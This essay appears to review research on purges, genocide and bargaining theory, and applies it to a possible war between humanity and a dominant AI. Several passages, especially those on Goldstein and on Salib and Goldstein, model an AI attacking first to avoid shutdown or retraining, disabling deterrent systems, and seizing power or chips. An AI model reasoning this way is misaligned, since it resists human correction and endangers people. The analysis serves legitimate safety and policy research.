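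The result fits the finding of Cederman and colleagues that killing members of an ethnic group makes a later civil war with it more likely. They have only tentative evidence on whether such killing worsens a war that has already begun. Together, the two studies suggest that the backlash is most serious when the victims, like the targets of preventive killing, are not fighting the government at the time, either because no war has started or because it is over.

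This evidence has two limitations. A government may attack a group because it has good reason to expect a rebellion, in which case some of the later wars would have happened anyway. The cases of renewed fighting also exclude groups that were nearly wiped out, because those groups couldn't start another war.

Some victors still kill civilians. Uzonyi (2015), in *Civil War Victory and the Onset of Genocide and Politicide*, argues that governments are more likely to begin a mass killing after a civil war with a clear winner than after one that ends in a settlement or stalemate, because the winner does not have to fear armed resistance. The winner may still fear that the losers will recover. But if Uzonyi is right, defeat does not make people safe, and a victor's strength can make killing more likely by making it less risky. A dominant AI would also have little armed resistance to fear.

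### The conditions for success

The cases fit Downes's conditions fairly well. Chechnya is about the size of New Jersey, and its rebels fell from an estimated 10,000 or more at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 active fighters by 2005. The Vietcong could draw on a large population and had North Vietnam's support. The southern Sudanese did well only when neighbouring countries helped them. Four wars are a small sample, and Downes derived his conditions from one of them, but the reasons outside supply makes a difference in Sudan don't depend on his argument.

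Downes's conditions also fit Kalyvas's point that people with nobody to protect them cannot defect. The partisans around Liakhovo suggest that such people submit only while the killer seems likely to win. Humanity facing a dominant AI would have no foreign ally and nobody strong enough to protect it, but its population would not be small or confined to a small area.

Scholars disagree about whether killing civilians works differently in ethnic wars. In Pischedda's summary, Chaim Kaufmann argues that people in an ethnic war can rarely change sides, so a government gains by controlling territory and loses little by angering people it could never have won over. Kalyvas replies, in effect, that people do change sides when survival requires it. Guatemala shows how hard the question is to settle. Cederman and his co-authors say that the army's campaign against the Maya increased support for the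 rebels, while the anthropologist David Stoll considers the army's reprisals against whole communities an effective way of fighting the rebels. Both could be right if the army gained control of the villages faster than the rebels could make use of their new supporters.

Killing civilians seems to have sometimes suppressed insurgencies, mostly where the rebels were already isolated and weak, and to have often strengthened rebels who had a refuge and a supplier. Lyall's uncomfortable conclusion is that the best practical argument against such killing, that it never works, will be false in some wars.

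A government deciding whether to kill needs to compare killing with milder policies, but few studies do so. Lyall could not, because the Russian army never tried to win over Chechen villagers. Dell and Querubin came closer by comparing neighbouring military regions in Vietnam, one of which relied on overwhelming firepower while the other put more effort into winning people's support. Relying on firepower probably led to more insurgent attacks, and it worsened people's opinion of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government.

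## Killing political rivals and the educated

Besides rebels, rulers fear people they already have power over, such as generals and ministers who could overthrow them, or teachers, priests and officers who could organise resistance in a conquered population. They have killed people in both groups, for different reasons and with different results.

### Why a ruler and his allies cannot trust each other

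A dictator needs generals, police chiefs and party bosses to rule, and some of them could replace him. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models this as an ongoing conflict in which the dictator can use his position to take more power at his allies' expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup. No court can enforce promises between them, so neither side can rely on the other's word, which is known as a commitment problem.

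Dictators face a real danger from rivals. According to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence. Paine cites an estimate that successful coups account for 35 percent of the collapses of authoritarian regimes since 1945, more than any other cause. In *Genocidal Consolidation*, van der Maat (2020) considers a coup deadlier for the leader than a rebellion, because it comes suddenly, from people close to him, and seldom gives him time to retreat.

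Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to stop insiders from seizing power. He may give key posts to relatives or members of his own ethnic group, reshuffle his ministers, or purge officers with their own following. A purge can mean anything from demotion to execution. Some rulers instead share power through a politburo or a legislature where their allies can monitor them. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such bodies help a regime last, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

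### Purges and opportunity

Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators tend to purge rivals when the risk of a coup is low. A purge warns the people it threatens, who may strike before they lose the means to do so. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken over key state buildings.

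In Sudduth's model, a group of powerful insiders could overthrow the ruler with probability p1 now and p2 later. If the ruler starts a purge of size c now, it takes effect only later, reducing their later chance to p2/(1 + c). They rebel at once if p1 is greater than this reduced chance and otherwise wait, so the largest purge they will tolerate is p2/p1 − 1. If their chance of success is 20 percent now and would recover to 50 percent, the ruler can carry out a purge of size 1.5 without provoking a rebellion, which holds their later chance down to 20 percent. If they are stronger now than they expect to be later, they will rebel whatever he does, so a purge gains him nothing.

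Sudduth tested the idea on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She reasoned that a leader who has just taken power in a coup is safe for a while, because the coup has shown everyone that enough armed men support him. Such leaders were less likely than others to lose power to a coup in their first two years, and more likely to purge the military in their first five. Leaders who had come to power in other ways were in most danger at the beginning and purged least then.

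This evidence is partly circular, because the new rulers who purged most may have been safe as a result of their purges. Sudduth also finds that rulers purge more when the risk of a coup falls below its usual level in their country, but she has to estimate that risk from factors such as how the ruler came to power and how long he has held it. Baturo and Olar warn that research on this subject can confuse purges with ordinary reshuffles. The theory does explain why so many rulers turn on their own supporters soon after winning, which fear alone doesn't.

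A failed coup gives a ruler both a motive and an opportunity to purge rivals. Timoneda and Chin find that dictators make large, rapid gains in personal power after failed coups. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, find that authoritarian leaders who purged more severely after surviving a coup attempt stayed in office longer, while democratic leaders saw no such benefit. Purges may help less than this correlation suggests, since a ruler strong enough to punish many conspirators was probably strong enough to stay in power anyway.

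Purges are common. *Purging Militaries* introduced a later dataset of 1,007 purges between 1965 and 2005. Sudduth notes that rulers very rarely kill large numbers of insiders, and that a ruler needs complete control of his secret police to attempt it. A ruler with that much control usually no longer needs to do so.

### Excluding ethnic rivals

A ruler may also shut a rival's whole ethnic group out of government. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) argues that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa do this, even though it may cause a civil war, because of the same distrust between people who share power. Rivals inside the government can stage a coup, while excluded ones have to start a rebellion, often far from the capital. The political scientist David Laitin, in his endorsement of Roessler's later book on the subject, says presidents would rather risk a distant civil war than a palace coup.

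They are less likely to make that choice when the excluded group could fight its way to the capital. A review of *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* reports that where both the government and its challengers are strong, power-sharing is more likely and rebellion less likely, but the risk of a coup is higher. A group's ability to retaliate therefore seems to have protected it from exclusion.

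### Stalin's officers

Stalin's purge of the Red Army is the best-known example of the damage a purge can do. In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders on charges of conspiring with Germany, and the police shot them. Historians have found no credible evidence of a plot. By early 1939 three of the Red Army's five marshals were dead, along with most of the men who had commanded its armies and corps. Stalin had defeated his political opponents and controlled the secret police before he purged the army, as Sudduth's reasoning would lead one to expect.

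Historians disagree about the size of this purge. In older Western accounts, the army lost up to half of its officers. The historian Roger Reese, using Soviet figures that became available around 1990, found that the officer corps was much larger, and the purge smaller, than previously thought. By his count the army discharged about 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938, and had reinstated about a third of them by 1940. The purge did the most damage in the highest ranks, where experience was hardest to replace.

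Historians also disagree about how much the purge harmed the Red Army. The army fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 and suffered enormous defeats when Germany invaded in 1941. But it was also expanding so fast that it would have been short of trained officers even without the purge. The purge's effect on Germany is clearer, because German leaders counted it among their reasons for expecting a quick victory. Stalin's precaution against a nonexistent plot with Germany may therefore have encouraged Germany to attack.

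### Killing outsiders to defeat insiders

Van der Maat finds it odd that leaders in Rwanda, Cambodia and Mao's China killed masses of civilians while purging their own colleagues. Killing civilians provokes resistance and purging colleagues invites a coup, so one would expect a careful ruler to secure his position before attacking anyone else. He also estimates that in about 40 percent of episodes of mass violence, the victims lived in areas the government firmly controlled, so the aim cannot have been to cut guerrillas off from their supporters.

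Van der Maat argues that these leaders were too weak to purge their colleagues directly. Attacking an outside group wins the leader followers among people who profit from the attack. It also forces officials across the country to take sides. Those who object reveal themselves as opponents, while a rival's supporters can save themselves by keeping quiet, which they could not do if the leader attacked their faction openly. This isolates the rival, and the leader can then remove him. Van der Maat calls this "genocidal consolidation". It differs from Sudduth's account, in which rulers wait until their opponents are weak, because here leaders use mass killing to weaken them.

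In April 1994, as the killing of Tutsi began, two factions of Rwanda's Hutu elite, extremists and reformists, were fighting for control of the state. Within about two weeks the extremists had taken over every region the government held and removed the reformist commanders and provincial chiefs. But defeating these rivals led them to lose the war against the Rwandan Patriotic Front, which took the country three months later.

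Van der Maat tested the theory on nondemocratic countries from 1950 to 2004, counting as mass violence any campaign that killed at least 10,000 civilians in a year. He found 12 campaigns that began outside guerrilla warfare. Six of them followed signs of rivalry within the regime (coups, attempted coups or rumours of coups), and years with such signs made up about a ninth of the years studied. The risk of such a campaign was about eight times as high in those years, but 98 percent of them passed without one. Leaders purged powerful colleagues in half of the years when they were carrying out these campaigns, compared with 13 percent of other years. Ten leaders who started one were less likely than similar leaders to die violently or go to prison in the next five years.

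Twelve cases are very few, and van der Maat counts each as consolidation because it took place outside a guerrilla campaign. The contrast with guerrilla wars is also weaker than it looks, because mass killing in those wars began nearly three times as often in years of rivalry as in other years, though the difference is not statistically significant once he accounts for other factors.

Killing can also create rivals. One of the purges he counts is Mao's removal of Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, in 1959. Peng had just criticised the Great Leap Forward, which was already causing hunger, so the disaster helped to make him a rival.

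In the article, van der Maat says he is not arguing that ideology is unimportant. His later book, *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024), argues that mass killing is a rational response to rivalry and not ideological at all. The evidence supports the article better than the book. Rivalry may explain why Rwanda's extremists acted in April 1994, but not why they chose the Tutsi. The book also includes a chapter on Ivory Coast, where rivalry and ideology were both present but no mass killing followed.

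If van der Maat is right, the strategic account needs a correction. These leaders killed for security, but most of the people they killed were not the people they feared. Most of the victims were already harmless, so they could not have saved themselves by becoming less of a threat. An AI without rivals would not have this motive for killing harmless people, but several AIs competing for power might, if attacking people helped one of them gain allies or expose its opponents.

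### Poland's officers and teachers

Most people in a conquered country have no place in the conqueror's regime and no chance of staging a coup, but the conqueror fears that some of them could lead the rest.

Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in September 1939. In March 1940 Lavrenty Beria, head of the Soviet secret police, proposed to Stalin that his men shoot 14,700 Poles held in prisoner-of-war camps and another 11,000 in prisons. Those in the camps were mainly army officers and policemen, with some officials and landowners. Many of the officers were reservists who worked as teachers, doctors or lawyers in peacetime. Beria called them all committed enemies of Soviet power, accused them of agitating in the camps, and wrote that each was only waiting for his release to join the struggle against it. The Soviet leadership agreed, and that spring the secret police killed nearly 22,000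 of the prisoners, in the Katyn forest and elsewhere.

This was a pure case of preventive reasoning, since Beria's main charge was about what the men would do if freed. That was a reason to keep them in prison, but he did not explain why prison would not be enough.

Fifteen months later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Stalin needed Polish soldiers. He let General Władysław Anders recruit an army from the surviving prisoners, but Anders could not find most of the officers he expected. In April 1943 Germany announced the discovery of the graves at Katyn. The Polish government in exile asked for a Red Cross investigation, and Stalin broke off relations with it. Communists took control of Poland after the war, but the Red Army's presence is enough to explain that without the killings at Katyn.

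In the part of Poland it occupied, Germany killed tens of thousands of teachers, priests, lawyers, landowners, officers and local activists between the invasion and the summer of 1940. The stated fear was that they would lead a national resistance. Hans Frank, who governed central Poland, told his police chiefs in May 1940 that Hitler wanted the existing leadership class liquidated and any that replaced it removed in good time. That month Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, proposed that most Polish children should have no more than four years of schooling.

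Hitler was right that new leaders would appear. By 1944 Poland's main underground army had several hundred thousand members, and that August it rose against the Germans in Warsaw. Secret schools and universities had been teaching for years. The killings had removed many potential organisers, but Poland's government abroad could still appoint others, and the occupation gave ordinary people little reason to think obedience would keep them safe.

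### Burundi and Cambodia

In April 1972 Hutu rebels in southern Burundi attacked and killed Tutsi. Michel Micombero's Tutsi-led government responded with killings that, van der Maat notes, spread immediately across the whole country, far beyond the province where the rebels were active. The army and its helpers singled out Hutu who were educated or held positions, including soldiers, civil servants, teachers, clergy, university students and even secondary-school pupils. Estimates of the death toll commonly range from 100,000 to 300,000. The government claimed to be stopping a Hutu plot to exterminate the Tutsi, but most of the dead had no connection with the rebellion.

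Van der Maat suggests that the regime's leaders also wanted to purge Tutsi rivals. Two Tutsi factions had been competing for control of the regime, and there was talk of a coup plot in late 1971. He admits he has no conclusive evidence of a purge in Burundi, only circumstantial evidence that Micombero's position was stronger afterwards. The two explanations are compatible, since a faction worried about its Tutsi rivals could still have feared an educated Hutu class.

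The killings did suppress Hutu opposition inside the country for some years. But many Hutu had fled, and in 1980 refugees in Tanzania founded Palipehutu, a movement that later took up arms. In 1993 Burundi elected its first Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye, who had fled to Rwanda as a student in 1972. Tutsi soldiers murdered him a few months later, and the civil war that followed lasted more than a decade. The killings had gained the regime about twenty years, by which time the children of those killed in 1972 had grown up. One of them, Pierre Nkurunziza, became a rebel leader and then, in 2005, president.

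The Khmer Rouge took over Cambodia in April 1975. They killed the defeated government's officers and officials, then many teachers, doctors, students and other educated townspeople, whom they accused of being class enemies or foreign agents. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in under four years, from hunger, disease and overwork as well as murder. Van der Maat points out that the old government had been thoroughly beaten, so it cannot explain four years of killing.

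Educated Cambodians never mounted a serious resistance inside the country, and the regime's own officials proved more dangerous to it. By 1979 Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, had purged the heads of five of the country's six zones, and when he turned on the eastern zone in 1978 its troops rebelled. Van der Maat thinks leaders who kill in this way exchange an immediate danger at home for a lesser one abroad. In Cambodia the two dangers combined when some eastern officers, among them Heng Samrin and Hun Sen, escaped to Vietnam and returned with the Vietnamese army that overthrew Pol Pot in January 1979.

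### When the threat returns

A rival is dangerous because he could take the ruler's office, and after his death someone else still could. In *To Purge or Not to Purge*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) find that dictators are more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation, who have independent power and connections. Their successors usually start with less of both, but they command the same troops and may come to want the ruler's job. Sudduth finds that rulers who have purged more often are more likely to purge again. That may only mean that some rulers are harsher than others, but it does not suggest that purges end the threat from rivals.

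Van der Maat names five rulers who he thinks survived by defeating their rivals. Four of them eventually lost power to their own armies.

| Ruler | Killing began | Lost power | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayibanda, Rwanda | 1963 | 1973, army coup | about 10 |
| Gowon, Nigeria | 1966 | 1975, army coup | about 9 |
| Amin, Uganda | 1971 | 1979, Tanzanian invasion | about 8 |
| Micombero, Burundi | 1972 | 1976, army coup | about 4 |
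| Bashir, Sudan | 2002 | 2019, army coup | about 17 |

Only Micombero lost power within the five years that van der Maat's comparison covers. The median dictator rules for six years in total, so by their own standards most of these men benefited from the killing, though none of them ended the threat from his own officers.

An educated class takes longer to replace than a general, because its successors have to grow up and go to school. The time this takes depends on who escapes and who can still teach. In Poland, which had an exiled government and many surviving teachers, an organised resistance formed almost at once. In Burundi, organised resistance took most of a generation to form, and it did so largely among refugees. A ruler who wants to prevent any recovery has to keep killing, as Hitler intended, or keep the next generation ignorant, as Himmler proposed.

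An AI that feared, as Soares suggests, that people might build a rival to it would face the same problem. Few people know how to build one, but if the AI killed only them, others could learn from the records they left. The AI would then have to destroy or guard that knowledge, watch everyone who might recover it, or kill far more people. It could guard the knowledge, or the computers needed to use it, without killing anyone.

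## Why enemies cannot make a lasting deal

Killing people out of fear often harms the killers too. Stalin lost experienced commanders, and Burundi's army drove out refugees who later took up arms against it. A ruler and the group he fears could often both do better by agreeing on terms, such as the group giving up its weapons in return for safety. Political scientists have a standard account of why enemies fail to reach or keep such agreements. They developed it to explain wars, and it explains less about massacres, but writers on AI have borrowed it almost unchanged.

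### The bargaining model of war

James Fearon set out the bargaining model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell extended it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In the model, two sides want the same prize, which has a value of 1 and can be divided in any proportion. They can agree on a division, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes everything. Fighting destroys something, whoever wins.

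Suppose two sides are disputing something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.8 to it and nothing to its enemy, and both prefer a division that gives the stronger side between 0.8 and 1. The division may be very unfair, but there is always one that both sides prefer to war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from this result in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Most conflicts do not end in war, so anyone who predicts a war between people and AI has to explain what would prevent a deal.

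One obstacle is misjudgement. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from fighting, and no division of a prize of 1 can give both 0.6. They could correct the mistake by showing each other their forces, but a side that seems stronger gets better terms, so neither has much reason to believe what the other shows. Misjudgement explains some wars, but it explains little about the killing of plainly helpless people, because in those cases nobody is wrong about who would win.

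Two sides that judge their chances correctly may still fight because of the same commitment problem that exists between dictators and their generals. This problem is most dangerous when power is shifting quickly from one side to the other.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

In a simple example, two sides compete for a prize of 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes. Each side loses 0.1 by going to war, whether or not it wins. The stronger side would win with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.5 in the second, because its enemy is growing or arming.

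If the stronger side fights now, it expects nine-tenths of the two prizes less the cost of the war, or 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most all of the first prize plus whatever its enemy later concedes of the second. By then the enemy could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it will accept no less than 0.4, which leaves the stronger side 0.6. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.6 to the stronger side, so it attacks.

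The war wastes 0.2. The weaker side would expect only 0.1 if attacked, so both sides would be better off if the stronger side got 1.8 and the weaker side 0.2. To reach that outcome, the weaker side would have to promise to take no more than 0.2 of the second prize. It would gladly promise this, but once it had grown stronger it could get 0.4 by threatening war, so it would have no reason to keep the promise.

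With slightly different numbers, the two sides could keep the peace. If the stronger side expected its later odds to fall only to 0.7, peace could be worth up to 1.8 to it, more than it gets by fighting. If each side lost 0.2 in a war, fighting now would be worth 1.6 and peace up to 1.7. The temptation to attack early depends on how far the balance will shift and how much each side would lose in a war.

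Disarmament could also prevent the war by stopping the shift. If limits on the weaker side's forces held the stronger side's odds at 0.9, the weaker side could gain nothing by fighting in the second period. It would accept as little as 0.1 overall, which is what it would get by fighting now, leaving up to 1.9 for the stronger side. For example, the two could split each prize 0.9 to 0.1, and neither would gain by fighting in either period.

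The example assumes that victory lasts, since the winner collects the second prize only if the loser stays beaten. A victor can keep an enemy down by occupying its land, disarming it, expelling it or killing it, and nothing in the model favours killing. Suppose that guarding a beaten enemy reduces the victor's payoff in the second period by 0.05. Attacking now is still worth 1.655, which is more than peace. Killing would be better for the victor than guarding only if it reduced the payoff by less than 0.05, after counting lost labour, retaliation, and the harder resistance of people who expected to die. The example therefore supports preventive war more strongly than it supports extermination.

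### Why the weaker side keeps its weapons

The weaker side also has a commitment problem. While it is armed, the stronger side would suffer losses by attacking it. If the weaker side disarms completely, the stronger side no longer faces those losses, which were its main reason for keeping its promises. In the classic example, Carthage handed over its weapons to Rome in 149 BC and then learned that its people must also abandon their city.

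How much this fear should count depends on the group's chances if it fights. Suppose that the losers of a war will die. A group with a 10 percent chance of winning should disarm if it thinks its enemy is more than 10 percent likely to spare it, while a group with an even chance of winning should disarm only if it thinks this is at least 50 percent likely. This reasoning suggests that the groups that hold out will mostly be those with a fair chance of winning, and that a desperate group may submit to an enemy it hardly trusts.

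This difficulty is built into civil wars, because the two sides must end up living in one state with one army. The political scientist Barbara Walter has argued that peace talks often fail for this reason, even when the sides agree on land and government posts, and that they succeed more often when an outside power guarantees everyone's safety while the fighters disarm.

### Rwanda's power-sharing agreement

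Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, citing Scott Straus, that preventive war can in the worst case end in genocide. Rwanda is a good test of how this happens, because its Hutu extremists faced an agreement that would have given real power to an enemy they already feared.

In August 1993, after nearly three years of war, President Juvénal Habyarimana's government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania. They agreed to share the ministries and merge their armies. The mostly Tutsi rebels would supply 40 percent of the soldiers and half of the officers, although Tutsi were a small minority of the population. The most extreme Hutu party got no ministry. On 6 April 1994, before the two sides formed their joint government, someone shot down the president's plane, and the killing began within hours.

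Several facts suggest that the extremists acted out of fear of this agreement. The rebels had shown in a February 1993 offensive that they were the better army, and French troops had helped protect the capital. With half the officers in a merged army, the rebels might have been able to take the rest of the state, and they could not convincingly promise not to. Two months after the signing, Tutsi soldiers in neighbouring Burundi murdered Ndadaye, its Hutu president. Rwandan extremists presented this as proof of what Tutsi officers would do.

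The choice of the first victims is better evidence. On 7 April soldiers killed the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and the head of the constitutional court. Both were Hutu and important to installing the new government. Killing them made sense for people who wanted to stop the agreement.

But the agreement collapsed within days, and the killing of Tutsi went on for about a hundred days. Farmers, schoolchildren and old people had no part in the joint government, and killing them did nothing to stop the rebel army advancing on the capital. Massacres of Tutsi had also begun in October 1990, almost three years before the agreement was signed, so the war explains those massacres better than the agreement does.

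It is also doubtful that the extremists rejected the agreement because they distrusted the rebels. It gave their party nothing, so they had reason to reject it even if they believed the rebels would honor it fully. In the terms of the model, the negotiators made a bad bargain by leaving out a faction that could get more by fighting. Other Hutu politicians had just as much to fear from a rebel takeover, but they supported the agreement, and some of them were killed for it.

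Scholars disagree about how far ahead the leaders planned the genocide. Alison Des Forges, who led Human Rights Watch's investigation, concluded that a small elite deliberately chose genocide to stay in power. Straus, who interviewed about 200 convicted killers, argues that the leaders escalated when the president died and the war resumed. The men he interviewed spoke more of fear of the rebels and pressure from other Hutu than of hatred, although prisoners have a reason to describe themselves that way. In 2008 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, a senior defence official, of genocide, but found that prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy to commit it before 7 April.

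On this evidence, fear of the agreement explains the attack on the Hutu moderates fairly well. It explains the extermination of the Tutsi only if the leaders also believed that every Tutsi was an enemy. Nothing in the agreement could have given them reason to believe that.

### Goldstein's case for a war with AI

Goldstein argues that people and AIs of roughly human-level power would find a deal unusually hard to reach because each side would struggle to judge the other's strength. No one can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. He also expects many people to keep believing that AI could never be a serious opponent. In the one-period example, people who were certain of victory would expect 0.9 from fighting, and an AI that gave itself a 30 percent chance would expect 0.2, so no division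 could satisfy both.

Humanity would also be losing power relative to AI. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep improving as developers use more data and computing power, to gain some abilities suddenly, and perhaps to speed up their own development. Fearon argued in a later paper that rational opponents can often get through a gradual shift in power by adjusting the terms of their deal as they go, so Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps. People who foresaw a jump might try to shut the AI down while they still could, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first.

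Some of the obvious compromises would themselves shift power. People might ask a misaligned AI to accept a reliable off-switch, or to stop improving itself. An AI that agreed would be like a group that hands over its weapons, and it would have only a promise that nobody would use the switch. If people instead let it improve itself a little, it would be a little stronger at the next negotiation.

Goldstein's most original argument is about how a war would be fought once it had begun. Enemies often limit a war without any written agreement, by stopping at a line that both can recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling gave coastlines and the refusal to use nuclear weapons or gas as examples. Goldstein models the choice with these payoffs, the AI's first:

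| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| AI fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does best by holding back if the other does too, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human armies have built up that confidence because each side has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. An AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. People would then have no obvious equivalent to spare in exchange for the safety of their own children.

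That suggests such a war would be very destructive, but it is not conclusive. An AI would want to protect some things, including computers and power supplies. Goldstein himself mentions a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard that enemies publish "price lists" in advance, which could match each city to a computing centre. He also suggests giving AIs a physical territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. Such limits protect people only while they can do some damage in return, and people facing a dominant AI might no longer be able to.

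### Property and contracts for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein analyse how the law affects this conflict. An AI is now legally its owner's property. A company has every reason to replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent with one that overlaps by 80 percent, and courts and police will support the company if the AI resists. Salib and Goldstein conclude that a capable misaligned AI would have to treat anyone who might side with its owner as a potential enemy.

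They reduce the situation to a choice between attacking and ignoring the other side. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. These are the payoffs, again with the AI's first:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
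| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the opponent attacks, attacking is worth 1,000 and ignoring the opponent is worth nothing. If the opponent is peaceful, attacking is worth 5,000 and ignoring the opponent is worth 3,000. Both sides therefore attack, although each would get three times as much if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had cooperated.

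The result assumes that a successful attack is worth more to the attacker than peace. If an attack wrecked so many power stations and factories that it was worth only 2,500, each side would do best to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein say that other kinds of game are possible and that they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because a side that broke it successfully would leave no court to enforce it. Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be deleted. In their example, such a right raises the AI's payoff when people exploit it from 0 to 1,500 and lowers people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking. But if a one-sided attack had been worth only 3,999 to people, they could not give the AI the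 1,000 it needs and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that lowered their payoff so much.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts, and sue people who harm them. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If the buyer refused to provide the computing time, a court could enforce the contract, because the amount at stake would be small and the court would still be functioning. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have seized by attacking, and can keep trading. Neither side has to trust the other's good intentions, since each can see that the other would lose by fighting.

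The proposal works only if people remain worth trading with. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs became better at every task, because an AI short of computing power could gain by paying people to maintain its machines and using its computing power for more valuable work. They admit that the argument fails if people also need the scarce resource to live. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

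### Whether trade would be enough

The total of 1,667 trades leaves out the possibility that trade might end. Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to the future would simply mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the future is not discounted too heavily. If there is a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that there will never be another, the expected value of all future trades is 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, no matter how many trades are possible, and attacking for 5,000 is better. With their numbers, trade is worth more than attacking only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06 percent each time. Salib and Goldstein say the numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. An AI that expected soon to have no use for people, or people who expected an AI soon to overpower them, would put a low value on future trade and face the original dilemma again.

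Even when both sides gain from trade, both attacking remains a stable outcome. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000, each side would still attack unless it thought the other more than 50 percent likely to stay peaceful. At 10,000, a one-in-six chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs rights before they are dangerous, so that an AI already has evidence of people's intentions when it can first choose between attack and peace.

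The human record on whether trade prevents violence is mixed. The economist Saumitra Jha found less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities with a history of trade between the two groups, and in one review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. But the Portuguese Inquisition pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because it could confiscate their property. Portugal lost much of its commerce as a result, but the merchants' value to the country did not protect them from an institution that gained by robbing them.

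Salib and Goldstein use that case to support giving AIs the right to sue, because an offer from someone who is free to destroy you is closer to a threat. People's own rights could be at risk in the same way if AIs became the stronger party, since a contract protects the weaker side only while someone can make the stronger side honour it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human work. They write that "We are dead either way" if the first AI to be considered for rights is that powerful.

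Their proposal could also help a weaker AI reach that position by letting it earn money and buy influence, weapons or computing power. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, require AIs to disclose how they use their computers, and impose heavy penalties for violations. They argue that, at worst, rights would postpone a conflict that would otherwise start at once. That holds only if the first payoff table is right and conflict without rights is nearly certain. Otherwise, people might be giving a dangerous AI time and money for little in return.

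They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips if an AI attacked. In the bargaining model, this would make war more damaging, which widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. It would also give the AI a strong reason to find and disable the system before doing anything else.

Both articles treat humanity as a single player, but a dominant AI would be dealing with many. Suppose that it wanted only an assurance that nobody would build a rival. Governments could promise this, but the promise would be worth little because they could not guarantee that every laboratory would comply. The AI would not need the promise if it controlled the supply of advanced chips. People would have no such protection against the AI. They would have given up the means of building a rival, which might have been their last way to threaten it, in return for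 an unenforceable promise from the AI.

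## Submission, disarmament or destruction of conquered peoples before modern times

Ancient and medieval victors could do almost anything they liked with a beaten city, and its people rarely had anyone who could make the victors keep a promise. The victors' choices are therefore good evidence of how much rulers valued keeping a defeated enemy alive. These choices ranged from demanding a yearly payment to exterminating the population, and victors often combined several.

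| Option | What the victor gained | What it cost or risked |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute | Regular income for few troops | The payer kept its walls and army and could stop paying |
| Hostages | A hold over the leading families | The hold ended if the victor killed the hostages |
| Disarmament | Weaker and slower revolts | The city could rearm, and its neighbours could attack it |
| Deportation | A scattered enemy and settlers for other regions | Transport, food and lost harvests |
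| Enslavement | Money from selling captives, and free land | Lost taxpayers, and harder resistance elsewhere |
| Killing the men, enslaving the rest | No army from that city for a generation | The same losses, and the price of the men |
| Killing everyone | Nobody left to take revenge | All future income, and even the price of captives |

### Mytilene and Melos

In the fifth century BC Athens ruled well over a hundred Greek cities, whose tribute paid for its fleet. Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, revolted in 428 BC and surrendered the next year. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. The next day it reconsidered. Thucydides gives the main speech on each side in *The Mitylenian Debate*.

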